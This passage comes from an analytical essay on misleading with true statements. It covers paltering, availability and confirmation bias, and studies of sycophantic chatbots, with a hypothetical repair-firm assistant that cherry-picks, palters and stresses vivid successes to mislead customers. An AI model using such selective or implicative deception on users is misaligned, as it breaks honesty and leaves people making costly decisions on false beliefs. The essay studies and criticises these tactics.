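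The experiment shows that a palter can hide a plan about as well as a lie can. It's less clear how much of the false belief the palter created. The sellers already knew that the firm built housing, so many of them might have guessed housing anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group in which buyers stayed silent. The palter gave sellers little new information, so if it did change their minds, it probably did so through what it implied.

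Paltering also has drawbacks for the palterer. In an online version with 98 pairs of real negotiators, when buyers reached a deal, those told to palter made 16% more profit than those told to be honest. But the palterers failed to reach a deal 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the honest group, which cancelled out the gain on average. The palterers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning what the buyers had known.

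In the same experiment, the researchers told the honest group to answer the question about the land accurately, directly and without lying, but 20% of them still paltered. Telling people not to lie evidently doesn't always stop them from misleading, and some of the group may not have seen paltering as breaking the instruction.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

Philosophers discuss the case of a woman on her deathbed who wants to know how her son is. Her doctor saw him in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. Many people think it would be better for the doctor to tell her that he was fine yesterday than that he is fine.

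Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that this common view is mistaken and that, all else being equal, deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them. A person who feels a need to deceive might therefore as well lie. Saul makes an exception for a few special contexts. One example is the witness box, according to Times Higher Education's review of her book *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*.

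Webber (2013) replies in *Liar!* that lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. People who catch someone misleading them have reason to distrust what that person implies but can still trust what the person asserts, whereas a lie gives them reason to distrust both, because anyone willing to assert falsehoods can't be relied on to cooperate in conversation either. Society needs reliable informants, so Webber thinks it has good reason to condemn lying more harshly.

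Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard never said yes or no. Viewers could see that he was avoiding the question but wouldn't lie to escape it. Webber thinks this may even have made his assertions more credible.

The repair customer could use Paxman's method. If they asked whether any of the last ten jobs had failed, an assistant that never says anything false would have to admit it or visibly avoid the question. This is an advantage of sticking to true statements, but it only helps customers who suspect they need to ask again.

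People also don't seem to draw Webber's distinction in practice. Rogers and colleagues had 155 people imagine selling land to a buyer and later discovering what the buyer had known. They rated their trust in the buyer at 3.54 out of 7 if the buyer had been honest, 2.54 if the buyer had paltered and 2.18 if the buyer had lied. The difference between paltering and lying wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that a palterer can't count on keeping the credibility that Webber describes. It doesn't refute Webber, who is arguing about how people ought to respond, and the question didn't separate trust in assertions from trust in implications.

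Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, goes further than Saul, arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar needs the listener only to understand and accept a statement. A misleader also needs the listener to work out what it implies, and so exploits greater trust. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, argues the opposite on grounds of fairness. Words keep their meanings because people generally follow a convention of speaking truthfully. A liar, unlike a misleader, breaks this convention, which is unfair to the people who follow it.

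Schauer and Zeckhauser are more concerned with paltering that goes undetected. Palters are harder to detect than lies and easier to deny, since the speaker can claim that the listener misunderstood. There may also be many more ways to palter about something than to lie about it. They therefore suspect that paltering does more total harm than lying, though they have no data on this.

These arguments partly depend on different assumptions about whether people discover the deception. Webber's argument is strongest where people often find out that someone has deceived them and then have to decide how far to trust that person. The repair customer rates the assistant before any work is done and may never learn about the other failures, so Schauer and Zeckhauser's worry seems more relevant here. Training an assistant on those ratings would not penalize a successful palter.

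### Does paltering need a bias?

Whether paltering is as bad as lying is a separate question from whether it exploits a bias. The customer who asked about recent failures relied on something like a mental shortcut, the expectation that a relevant-sounding answer would address the question. But a bias also has to involve an error, and it isn't obvious that relying on this expectation was one.

Grice wanted to show that expecting cooperation is reasonable as well as normal, though he wasn't sure he could. He suggested that anyone who wants to exchange information has an interest in conversations that are worthwhile only if people mostly follow the maxims. Webber makes the stronger claim that listeners are obliged to assume cooperation. If either is right, the customer was listening as a person should, and the assistant deceived them by exploiting a sound habit. The customer may not have reasoned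 badly, just as a shopkeeper who accepts an excellent forged banknote may not have.

Whether listeners do well to trust what they hear depends on how common paltering is. Schauer and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a listener who can either believe every message or reject everything even slightly suspicious. The second policy rejects every palter, but also 10% of the honest messages. If 5% of messages are palters, a trusting listener is wrong 5% of the time and a suspicious one 9.5% of the time, so trust is the better policy. If 10% are palters, the trusting listener is wrong 10% of the time and the suspicious one 9%, so suspicion is slightly better.

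If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the policies do equally well when one message in eleven is a palter. But hiring a bad repair firm is much worse than asking a second question, so the customer should be suspicious even if palters are much rarer than that. Judging by the executives' answers, a buyer dealing with an experienced negotiator has even more reason for suspicion. Someone using an assistant that a company advertises as helpful and honest has less reason to be suspicious.

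People are predictably bad at noticing when a speaker hasn't answered the question. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version of the clip, but the moderator had asked him about health care in some versions and about illegal drug use in others. Afterwards, viewers had to pick the question he had been asked from four options.

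Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% remembered the question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. Many of those who saw the dodge thought the moderator had asked about health care, apparently because the speaker's answer had replaced the question in their memory. In another experiment, viewers rated the speaker more highly when he dodged smoothly than when he answered the right question with a lot of "um"s and "uh"s.

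Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they are mostly deciding whether they like and trust the speaker, which leaves little attention for checking whether his answer is relevant. Reminders helped a great deal. When the researchers told viewers in advance to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% of those who saw the dodge remembered the real question. In a later experiment, keeping the question on the screen raised the figure from 39% to 88%. Viewers also noticed when a dodge strayed too far from the question. When the moderator had asked about the War on Terror, 70% remembered the question.

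This looks much more like a bias. A speaker can predict the direction of the error, and the error shrinks when something draws people's attention to the question, much as Enke's hint reduced selection neglect.

The repair customer may be making a different error, though. Rogers and Norton's viewers were watching other people talk, while the customer asked the question, has a stake in the answer, and can still see the question in the chat window. Even a listener who remembers the question can fall for a palter. The customer knows that they asked about failures but thinks that "the last three jobs worked" answers the question. A politician who talks about health care when asked about drugs leaves the question about drugs open, whereas the assistant seems to have settled the question about failures.

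As with selection neglect, someone could remind the customer that the reply covered only three jobs. If the customer's confidence fell, although they had learned nothing new, some of it must have come from not noticing how little the assistant had said. But another customer might have noticed this from the start and trusted the reply anyway, because the company promises that its assistant will disclose any recent failures it knows about. The palter would deceive this customer too, without any error of judgment that deserves to be called a bias.

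A rule against exploiting biases would therefore cover only some palters, depending on how carefully the listener was thinking. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation can cover the rest if "misrepresenting information" includes implying something false. If it includes only false statements, an assistant could deceive its most careful users by paltering, and the definition would not count this as manipulation.

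## Salience and confirmation: true facts fitted to how people judge

Cherry-picking and paltering both keep something from the listener, but the assistant's third answer to the repair customer lists all 20 of the firm's jobs, including the 14 failures. It opens with a vivid account of the flooded kitchen. If the customer still ends up thinking too well of the firm, the reason must be how people judge facts, even when none are withheld.

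### Judging by what comes to mind

The assistant's vivid opening relies on availability bias. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) traced this bias to a shortcut that usually works. People recall common things more easily than rare ones, so someone can estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. But things other than frequency also make examples easy to recall, and then the shortcut leads to predictable errors.

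The letter K is about twice as common in the third position of English words as in the first, but words that start with K come to mind more easily. The two psychologists asked 152 people about K and four other letters that are more common in third place. Of the 152, 105 said that most of these letters were more common in first place. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

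Their experiment with famous names is closer to the repair case, because everyone received all the information. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. In two of the four lists, 19 names belonged to very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 to less famous men, such as William Fulbright. In the other two, the men were more famous. Afterwards, 86 people wrote down the names they remembered, and 99 others judged whether the list had more men or more women.

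The first group remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. In the second group, 80 of the 99 people wrongly said the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment can't show that those who recalled more famous names were the ones who misjudged the list. But the errors went in the direction we would expect if people judged by ease of recall, and Tversky and Kahneman produced them without leaving out any names.

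### Twenty jobs, all disclosed

Suppose the assistant describes the firm's six successes vividly and its 14 failures dryly, and the customer later remembers 65% of the successes and 42% of the failures, the same rates as for the famous and less famous names. The customer will remember about 3.9 successes and 5.9 failures. Under the earlier assumptions about good and bad firms, a customer judging from these memories would give the firm a 0.16 probability of being good. That probability would be 0.035 if the customer forgot just as many jobs but forgot successes and failures at the same rate, and 0.001 if the customer used the full record.

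The vivid successes leave this customer much too hopeful, but still fairly sure that the firm is bad. The customer would remember more successes than failures only if each success were more than 2.3 times as memorable as each failure. The famous names were only about 1.5 times as memorable as the others, but that changed people's answers because the lists were almost evenly balanced. Salience manipulation is therefore likely to matter most when the full record has nearly as many successes as failures. It's also easier to resist in writing, because a customer can scroll back and count the jobs, while people listening to a recording couldn't go back and count the names.

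A check for omissions would not flag the assistant's answer. Because the customer already has the full record, the belief gap here has to be defined more carefully, as the difference between what the customer believes after this presentation and what they would believe after a plainer one. No presentation is perfectly neutral, because some job has to come first, but "6 successes, 14 failures" comes close.

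### A headline with 55 million views

Salience can matter much more when a platform shows the same true story to millions of people. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, compared links about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still encouraged doubts about the vaccine. They reasoned that content has a large effect only if many people see it and it persuades them, so they estimated persuasion and exposure separately and then combined them.

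VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments on persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false claims about vaccines, and said before and after whether they intended to get vaccinated. Seeing one false claim lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other, 10,122 people took a similar test with 90 widely shared articles. Separate raters scored the headlines on qualities such as how surprising, plausible and familiar they were. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers accounted for that, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

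The researchers then used machine learning and ratings from the public to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each link by its views. Flagged links were more persuasive when people saw them, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. According to *Study*, a CIDRAP news report on the research, the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and the unflagged sceptical ones by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

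Fact-checkers don't look at everything, so some of the unflagged links may have contained falsehoods, and this isn't quite a comparison of false and true statements. The totals are also predictions about intentions. Allen and colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content, although 2.28% of Facebook's 233 million American users is about 5.3 million. The lower figure presumably allows for people who don't act on their intentions.

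However, in three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that seeing one true or false item about vaccination didn't significantly change people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. The two results may be compatible, since an average change of 1.5 points is hard to detect without thousands of participants. But the Facebook estimate multiplies small effects by very large audiences, so a modest error in the measured effects would greatly change the total.

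The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", with a note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating why. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all flagged links.

This article involved both selection and salience. The selection was in reporting one death, while the far larger number of people who had the vaccine and stayed well didn't make the news. A reader who took the story as typical would be showing selection neglect. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release about the study, notes that the article itself acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But the headline made the death salient by putting it next to the vaccine, and Facebook added to that salience by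 showing the headline to more than a fifth of its American users.

The article included the uncertainty but made it less prominent than the death, and the headline left much of it out. According to MIT Sloan, the vast majority of viewers probably never clicked, so for most people the effect was omission rather than salience manipulation. The headline also implied that the vaccine might have had something to do with the death, because few people would expect a newspaper to mention the vaccine otherwise.

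The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from availability bias. It measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not how common they thought deaths after vaccination were. Some readers may have inferred that a serious newspaper must have had good reason to run the story.

### Uneven scrutiny

How easily something comes to mind also depends on what people already expect. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which the psychologists Chapman and Chapman showed untrained participants drawings made by patients, along with descriptions of the patients' symptoms. People associate suspicion with eyes, and the participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. This kind of error persisted even when the symptom and the feature in the drawing appeared together less often than they would by chance.

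An assistant can use such expectations by choosing facts the customer will welcome. This selection policy exploits the customer's confirmation bias, which can take two forms: judging unwelcome facts more harshly than welcome ones, and looking mainly for welcome facts. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found both in people reading about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against claims they disliked, uncritically accepted claims they liked, and sought out sources on their own side when free to choose.

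The best-known experiment on harsh judging is in Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design and results. The participants were 48 Stanford students, half strongly in favor of capital punishment and half strongly against it. They read two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deterred murder and the other that it didn't. For each study, they read a card giving the result, then a description of its methods and criticisms of it.

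Supporters of capital punishment rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher than that of the other study, on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

Students seem to have begun judging harshly when they had something to criticise. After reading only the result of the study that found deterrence, opponents of capital punishment moved 0.4 points towards supporting it. After reading about the methods and criticisms, they reported having moved 0.9 points away from it. Supporters responded in much the same way to the study that found no deterrence.

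Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people and got very similar results. But they think the experiment can't show that mixed evidence drives people apart, because all participants saw both studies and there was no comparison group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards whatever the evidence supported. They add that replications have found no polarization when researchers measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

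People judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, but it doesn't usually make them believe the opposite. A customer who hoped the cheap firm was good would probably still think less of it after reading the full record, though perhaps not by as much as they should. They might blame some of the failures on old boilers or difficult customers. If they counted successes fully but gave each failure less than 43% of its proper weight, they would still think the firm was probably good after reading about 6 successes and 14 failures.

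An assistant that reports only welcome facts spares this customer the trouble of finding excuses. It also avoids the scrutiny the customer would have given the failures.

### One-sided search

A customer can also cause the selection by asking one-sided questions. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was just that the numbers increased.

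Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, learn that it fits the rule, and feel more confident. Any other set that follows the guess will also fit, so these tests cannot reveal that the rule is broader, but trying 1, 2, 3 would. Only 6 of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, review research showing that looking for examples that fit a guess is close to the best strategy when what someone wants to find is rare. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the true rule covers everything the guess covers and more.

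They also cite work by Leung and Urminsky on how people search the internet. People who wonder about caffeine often search for its health risks or its benefits rather than its health effects. The results support the idea they began with, and they don't notice that their search terms caused this. Similarly, a customer who asks "What has this firm done well?" will hear about successes even from a perfectly fair assistant.

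### Can it be rational to react unevenly?

Two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly, and still change their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite.

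They offer a similar explanation for the capital punishment experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that capital punishment deters crime, but thinks most experts probably disagree. She also assumes that if the experts are right, 90% of studies will find the truth, but if they are wrong, their prejudices will distort the research so much that studies are equally likely to support either conclusion.

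Two studies with opposite results are then more likely if the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts disagree with her, evidence that they are wrong is mostly evidence that she is right. The two studies should raise her probability from 0.8 to 0.88. Bob, who starts with the opposite beliefs about both deterrence and the experts, should lower his from 0.2 to 0.12.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the Stanford students used it. Their models also don't explain why, in some similar studies, only people with strong opinions moved apart. When they chose the assumptions in such models at random, people's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, so the effect is uncommon but not extremely rare. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that people can polarize while evaluating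 evidence without bias.

Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out a limit to such explanations. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person's present opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion, so they can't predict which way their opinion will move. Alice satisfies this condition. Before she sees any results, she knows that her confidence would be 0.88 after two conflicting studies, 0.96 after two in her favour, and 0.54 after two against her. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these average 0.8, which is her present confidence. Someone who could predict that reading about any topic would strengthen their existing view would violate the standard assumptions. Dorst thinks people often can predict this, and argues for changing those assumptions.

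An observer therefore can't infer confirmation bias just from seeing a customer discount the firm's failures, because the customer may know that the firm takes on difficult jobs that others refuse. To call it a bias, the observer would need to know that the customer had no such reason, or that the customer would have used the same reason to discount successes if they had disliked the firm.

### Chatbots that supply the confirming examples

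In Wason's task, people looked for confirming examples themselves, but an agreeable chatbot can supply them. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy, and Batista and Griffiths argue that it can mislead even people who have no confirmation bias.

In their mathematical model, a user sees some initial evidence, d₀, and adopts a hypothesis, h*, with a probability that matches how strongly the evidence supports it. The user tells the chatbot. A fair chatbot would respond with an example of how the world really is, and after many examples the user would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot responds with the kind of example that would be typical if h* were true. The user takes it for a fair one and updates correctly on that assumption. Averaged over all the hypotheses users might adopt and all the examples, d₁, they might see, the result is

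E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The average belief in each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before it, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user who keeps to one hypothesis sees more and more examples that fit it and becomes more confident.

For example, suppose half of a firm's potential customers guess that it is good and half guess that it is bad. A good firm succeeds in 70% of its jobs, so a customer who guesses "good" will typically hear about seven successes and three failures in ten examples, and will put the probability that the firm is good at 0.97. A customer who guesses "bad" will typically hear about three successes and seven failures, and will put it at 0.03. All the customers become confident, including the half who guessed wrong.

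The examples in the model don't have to be true. A truthful assistant with only six successes on file would run out of true examples after describing those six. The researchers' experiment is closer to selective truth. They gave 557 people a version of Wason's task in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

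In one group, the chatbot had instructions to pick sequences that fitted both the true rule and the participant's guess. In another, it picked sequences that fitted the rule but contradicted the guess. A third group saw random sequences of even numbers, and a fourth used the chatbot without instructions on how to choose sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
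|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as one designed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to have done more harm than the default choice of examples.

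The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on discovery. Discovery rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and those whose guesses it contradicted. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Guessing a number rule is also very different from choosing a repair firm, where people have more at stake and can check other sources.

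The random sequences also did better than the ones chosen to contradict people's guesses. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 disproves "goes up by two" but still suggests that the numbers have to increase, whereas a random one may disprove several wrong guesses at once. If so, an assistant that showed users a fair sample would help them much more than one that automatically argued against them.

### When every statement is true

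In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a chatbot that can't say anything false. They wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One man, for example, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. Chatbots in real cases may both say false things and choose agreeable ones, so the researchers used simulations to separate the two.

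In their model, a user wonders whether, for example, vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, and is more likely to state the one they currently find more probable. The chatbot then receives two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a "factual" sycophant reports whichever true fact best supports the opinion the user just stated. The user doesn't know about the sycophancy and updates their belief as if the fact had come from an impartial chatbot.

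When a user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives them a supporting fact 40% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that opinion, which is 64% of the time. When the user states the true opinion, the sycophantic chatbot can give a supporting fact 84% of the time.

A user who starts undecided states each opinion equally often, so at first each fact they hear has a 60% chance of favouring the truth, just as it would from an impartial chatbot. But if a few facts happen to favour the false opinion and push the user's belief in the truth below about 0.29, they state the false opinion so often that most of what they hear supports it. Each round then tends to push them further from the truth. This happens even though the chatbot isn't designed to promote either opinion and would have supported the truth just as readily.

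Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. The factual sycophant misled fewer users than one that could make things up, but even when it was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, it misled significantly more than an impartial chatbot did. If a chatbot selected facts this way in every round and the conversation could go on indefinitely, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the false claim, compared with 0.8% of those talking to an impartial chatbot. These two figures come from an exact calculation using the model's settings, not from the simulations.

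These users have no confirmation bias and make no calculation errors, but they have a false belief about how the chatbot chooses its facts. The researchers therefore also modelled informed users, who know how the chatbot works but not how often it is sycophantic. Informed users estimate that frequency from the chatbot's answers and discount the answers accordingly.

This helped a great deal, but a factual sycophant that was sycophantic in at least 20% of rounds still misled informed users more often than an impartial chatbot did. It was also more effective against these users than the chatbots that made things up. The researchers suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones, so users are slower to notice them.

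The remaining risk for informed users is small, though. By a general result in probability, someone who starts undecided and correctly understands how evidence reaches them has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. For informed users, this limit applies to their average risk across all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small increase can matter when a billion people use chatbots.

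For the large effect in this model, the listener therefore has to be mistaken but need not be biased. As with the five reported repairs, whether a real user's mistake is also selection neglect depends on what they had reason to suspect. Two people in the real cases, including the man who thought he was trapped in a false universe, came to suspect that their chatbots were just agreeing with them but kept spiralling.

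## Why informing and exploiting are not exclusive

The repair assistant's answers are hard to classify because the proposal treats informing people and exploiting them as opposites. That view depends on three premises, each of which sounds reasonable on its own:

1. Giving someone true and relevant evidence informs them.
2. Changing someone's belief through a predictable error of judgment exploits them.
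3. No act both informs and exploits the same person.

The assistant's report of five successful repairs both informs the customer and exploits their selection neglect. But the last premise rules this out, so at least one premise must be false.

The same act can both inform and exploit a customer. One could object that the true report doesn't really inform the customer, or that the customer isn't really making an error. Each objection is right about some cases, but neither shows that informing and exploiting are always separate.

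### Can a true sentence fail to inform?

A true sentence can be useless to the person who hears it, as when Yudkowsky's clever arguer finds something nice to say about every box. Perhaps, then, people are informed by the speaker's policy for selecting what to say rather than by the sentence itself.

In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) defines a signal as a rule that gives the probability of each message in each possible state of the world. The rule determines what the messages mean.

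On this view, true evidence fully informs a listener only if they know the policy used to select it. The repair customer doesn't know the assistant's policy, so the assistant hasn't fully informed them.

The customer still learns something true from the report, that the firm has done at least five jobs well, and this rules out the very worst firms. But the customer wanted to know whether to hire the firm, and the report moved them away from the answer that the full record supports.

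We could therefore say that a message informs only if it brings the listener closer to the truth on the question they care about. By that standard, the assistant's report doesn't inform the customer about this firm, but the same report about a better firm would. Suppose the file held 14 successes and 6 failures, so that someone who read it all would put the probability that the firm was good at 0.999. A customer who took the five reported successes as a fair sample would reach 0.986, while one who corrected for the assistant's policy would reach only 0.567. Selection neglect is an error, but here it brings the first customer closer to the truth than careful reasoning would, so the report informs that customer even by the stricter standard.

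The conflict remains when we judge the policy instead of the sentence. A policy of reporting five successes whenever possible is slightly informative, but a customer who doesn't account for the selection will still read far too much into each report.

### Could the error be sound reasoning?

Some researchers argue that reactions usually listed as biases are sensible. If this were true of every supposed bias, there would be no errors to exploit, and a speaker who relied on these reactions would only be giving people reasons.

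One such argument concerns framing effects, in which logically equivalent descriptions lead people to different judgments. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The common explanation, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it, is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, which makes the reaction look like a mistake.

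Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. Speakers don't choose between such descriptions at random, so their choice can reveal something relevant.

In one study, people playing research supervisors were more likely to give a team a larger budget if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study in which Sher and McKenzie had other people read that a team was either very impressive or very unimpressive, then asked them to describe its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successes when the team was impressive. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some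 reason to think that the speaker admires the team.

Sher and McKenzie prove in *Framing effects and rationality* that this inference is sound. If speakers are more likely to use a description when some condition holds, a listener who hears that description should think the condition more probable than one who hears the alternative. Suppose doctors mention a treatment's survival rate, instead of its death rate, 80% of the time when it is better than the usual treatment and 50% of the time when it isn't. A patient who starts at even odds should put the probability that the treatment is better at 0.62 after hearing the survival rate and 0.29 after hearing the death rate.

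This defence is weak because it assumes the speaker isn't choosing words to persuade. A salesman who always quotes the survival rate reveals nothing by quoting it, so a patient who hears it should stay at 0.5. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments, with 1,211 participants, that tested whether people allow for this. Framing effects were consistently smaller when the speaker and listener were competitors. They were only sometimes smaller when the speaker seemed to have little freedom to choose the frame, even though such a frame reveals little about the speaker's views. People seem to respond more to a speaker's motives than to whether they had a choice.

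The defence also doesn't cover every framing effect. In a well-known problem, a disease will kill 600 people, and participants choose between a safe programme and a gamble. Most prefer the safe programme when told it will save 200 people, but prefer the gamble when told that 400 will die under the safe programme. Each version describes both options in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, so it's unclear how the wording could imply that one is better. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that leaked information explains this effect. They suggest that people may have no settled preference between the options, in which case neither choice is a mistake. That is reasonable for a conflict of values, but not for judging whether a repair firm is good, because that question has a right answer.

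If the assistant says that six jobs went well, rather than that 14 went badly, a customer might infer that it thinks well of the firm. This would be a good inference if the speaker were sincere. As with paltering, the assistant may be exploiting a reasonable expectation about conversation rather than a bias.

#### Thinking about the worst case first

Availability bias has a different defence, based on the limits of people's time and attention. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suppose that people make a decision by imagining a few of its possible outcomes, and ask which few someone with limited time should imagine.

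Imagining each outcome as often as it would really happen works badly when a rare outcome is disastrous. In Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, a player has a 5/6 chance of a small thrill and a 1/6 chance of death. Someone who imagined outcomes in those proportions would need to imagine 51 games to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once. For a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal accident on a motorcycle ride without a helmet, they would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides for even a 50% chance of considering it.

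Lieder and colleagues show that a person with limited time should imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen. The best frequency for each outcome is roughly proportional to

p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|,

where p(o) is the outcome's probability, Δu(o) is how much the person gains or loses if it happens, and E[Δu] is the average gain or loss. The person then gives the extreme outcomes less weight, to make up for imagining them too often. In the roulette example, the formula makes half of the imagined games end in death, so 14 games are enough instead of 51. For the motorcycle ride, about half of the imagined rides would end in disaster, so a single one would give a 50% chance of considering it. People can't calculate the formula exactly, since it includes the average they are trying to estimate, so the model uses a reference point from past experience instead.

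This is a good defence of thinking about disasters before taking a risk, but a weaker one of judgments about how common disasters are. Someone who judged the danger of Russian roulette by how often death came to mind would put it at 1/2 instead of 1/6, and the researchers accept that people overestimate how often extreme events happen. The repair customer also has to judge a frequency, namely how often the firm succeeds.

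The model's correction also adjusts only for the listener's own tendency to imagine extreme outcomes too often, not for a speaker's choice of the most dramatic success in the file. Even the best available shortcut can produce errors that a speaker can predict.

#### Nudges as reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy (2019) gives a broader defence that covers many of the techniques known as nudges. A nudge presents options in a way that influences what people choose, without removing any option or making it more expensive. A cafeteria, for instance, might put fruit at eye level. Critics say that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but Levy argues that they usually work by giving people reasons. Making an option prominent or the default implicitly recommends it, and it is often rational to follow recommendations.

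One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% of the specialists ordered one. When others learned that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers thought the colleague's order should have made no difference. Levy replies that another doctor's judgment is evidence about what the patient needs.

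That seems right about the doctors, but it's less convincing for fruit at eye level. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, objects that seeing something as a recommendation is different from recognising one. He imagines someone who finds receipts on the pavement and takes each as advice to visit the shop that issued it. Even if somebody had dropped one of them as advice, this person wouldn't have recognised it as advice, because they would have reacted the same way to any receipt.

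Douglas thinks many people respond to nudges in a similar way. In one experiment on food placement, only 3 of 91 participants could identify the nudge afterwards. The nudge worked equally well whether or not the researchers explained why they had arranged the food that way. If people were following a recommendation, we might expect the explanation to make a difference.

Levy's defence wouldn't excuse the assistant even if it succeeded. He accepts that giving people bad reasons, for example by choosing a bad default, can undermine their autonomy, and he compares this to lying. If the customer takes the flooded kitchen as a recommendation, the assistant has recommended a firm that failed in 14 of its 20 jobs.

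#### The errors that remain

These defences show that some supposed errors are good inferences, but they don't account for all the errors in Enke's experiment on missing numbers. The participants were dealing with a computer, so they had no speaker's attitude to infer and no recommendation to follow. They might have ignored the missing numbers to save mental effort, but this neglect cost them money, and a one-line hint removed much of it.

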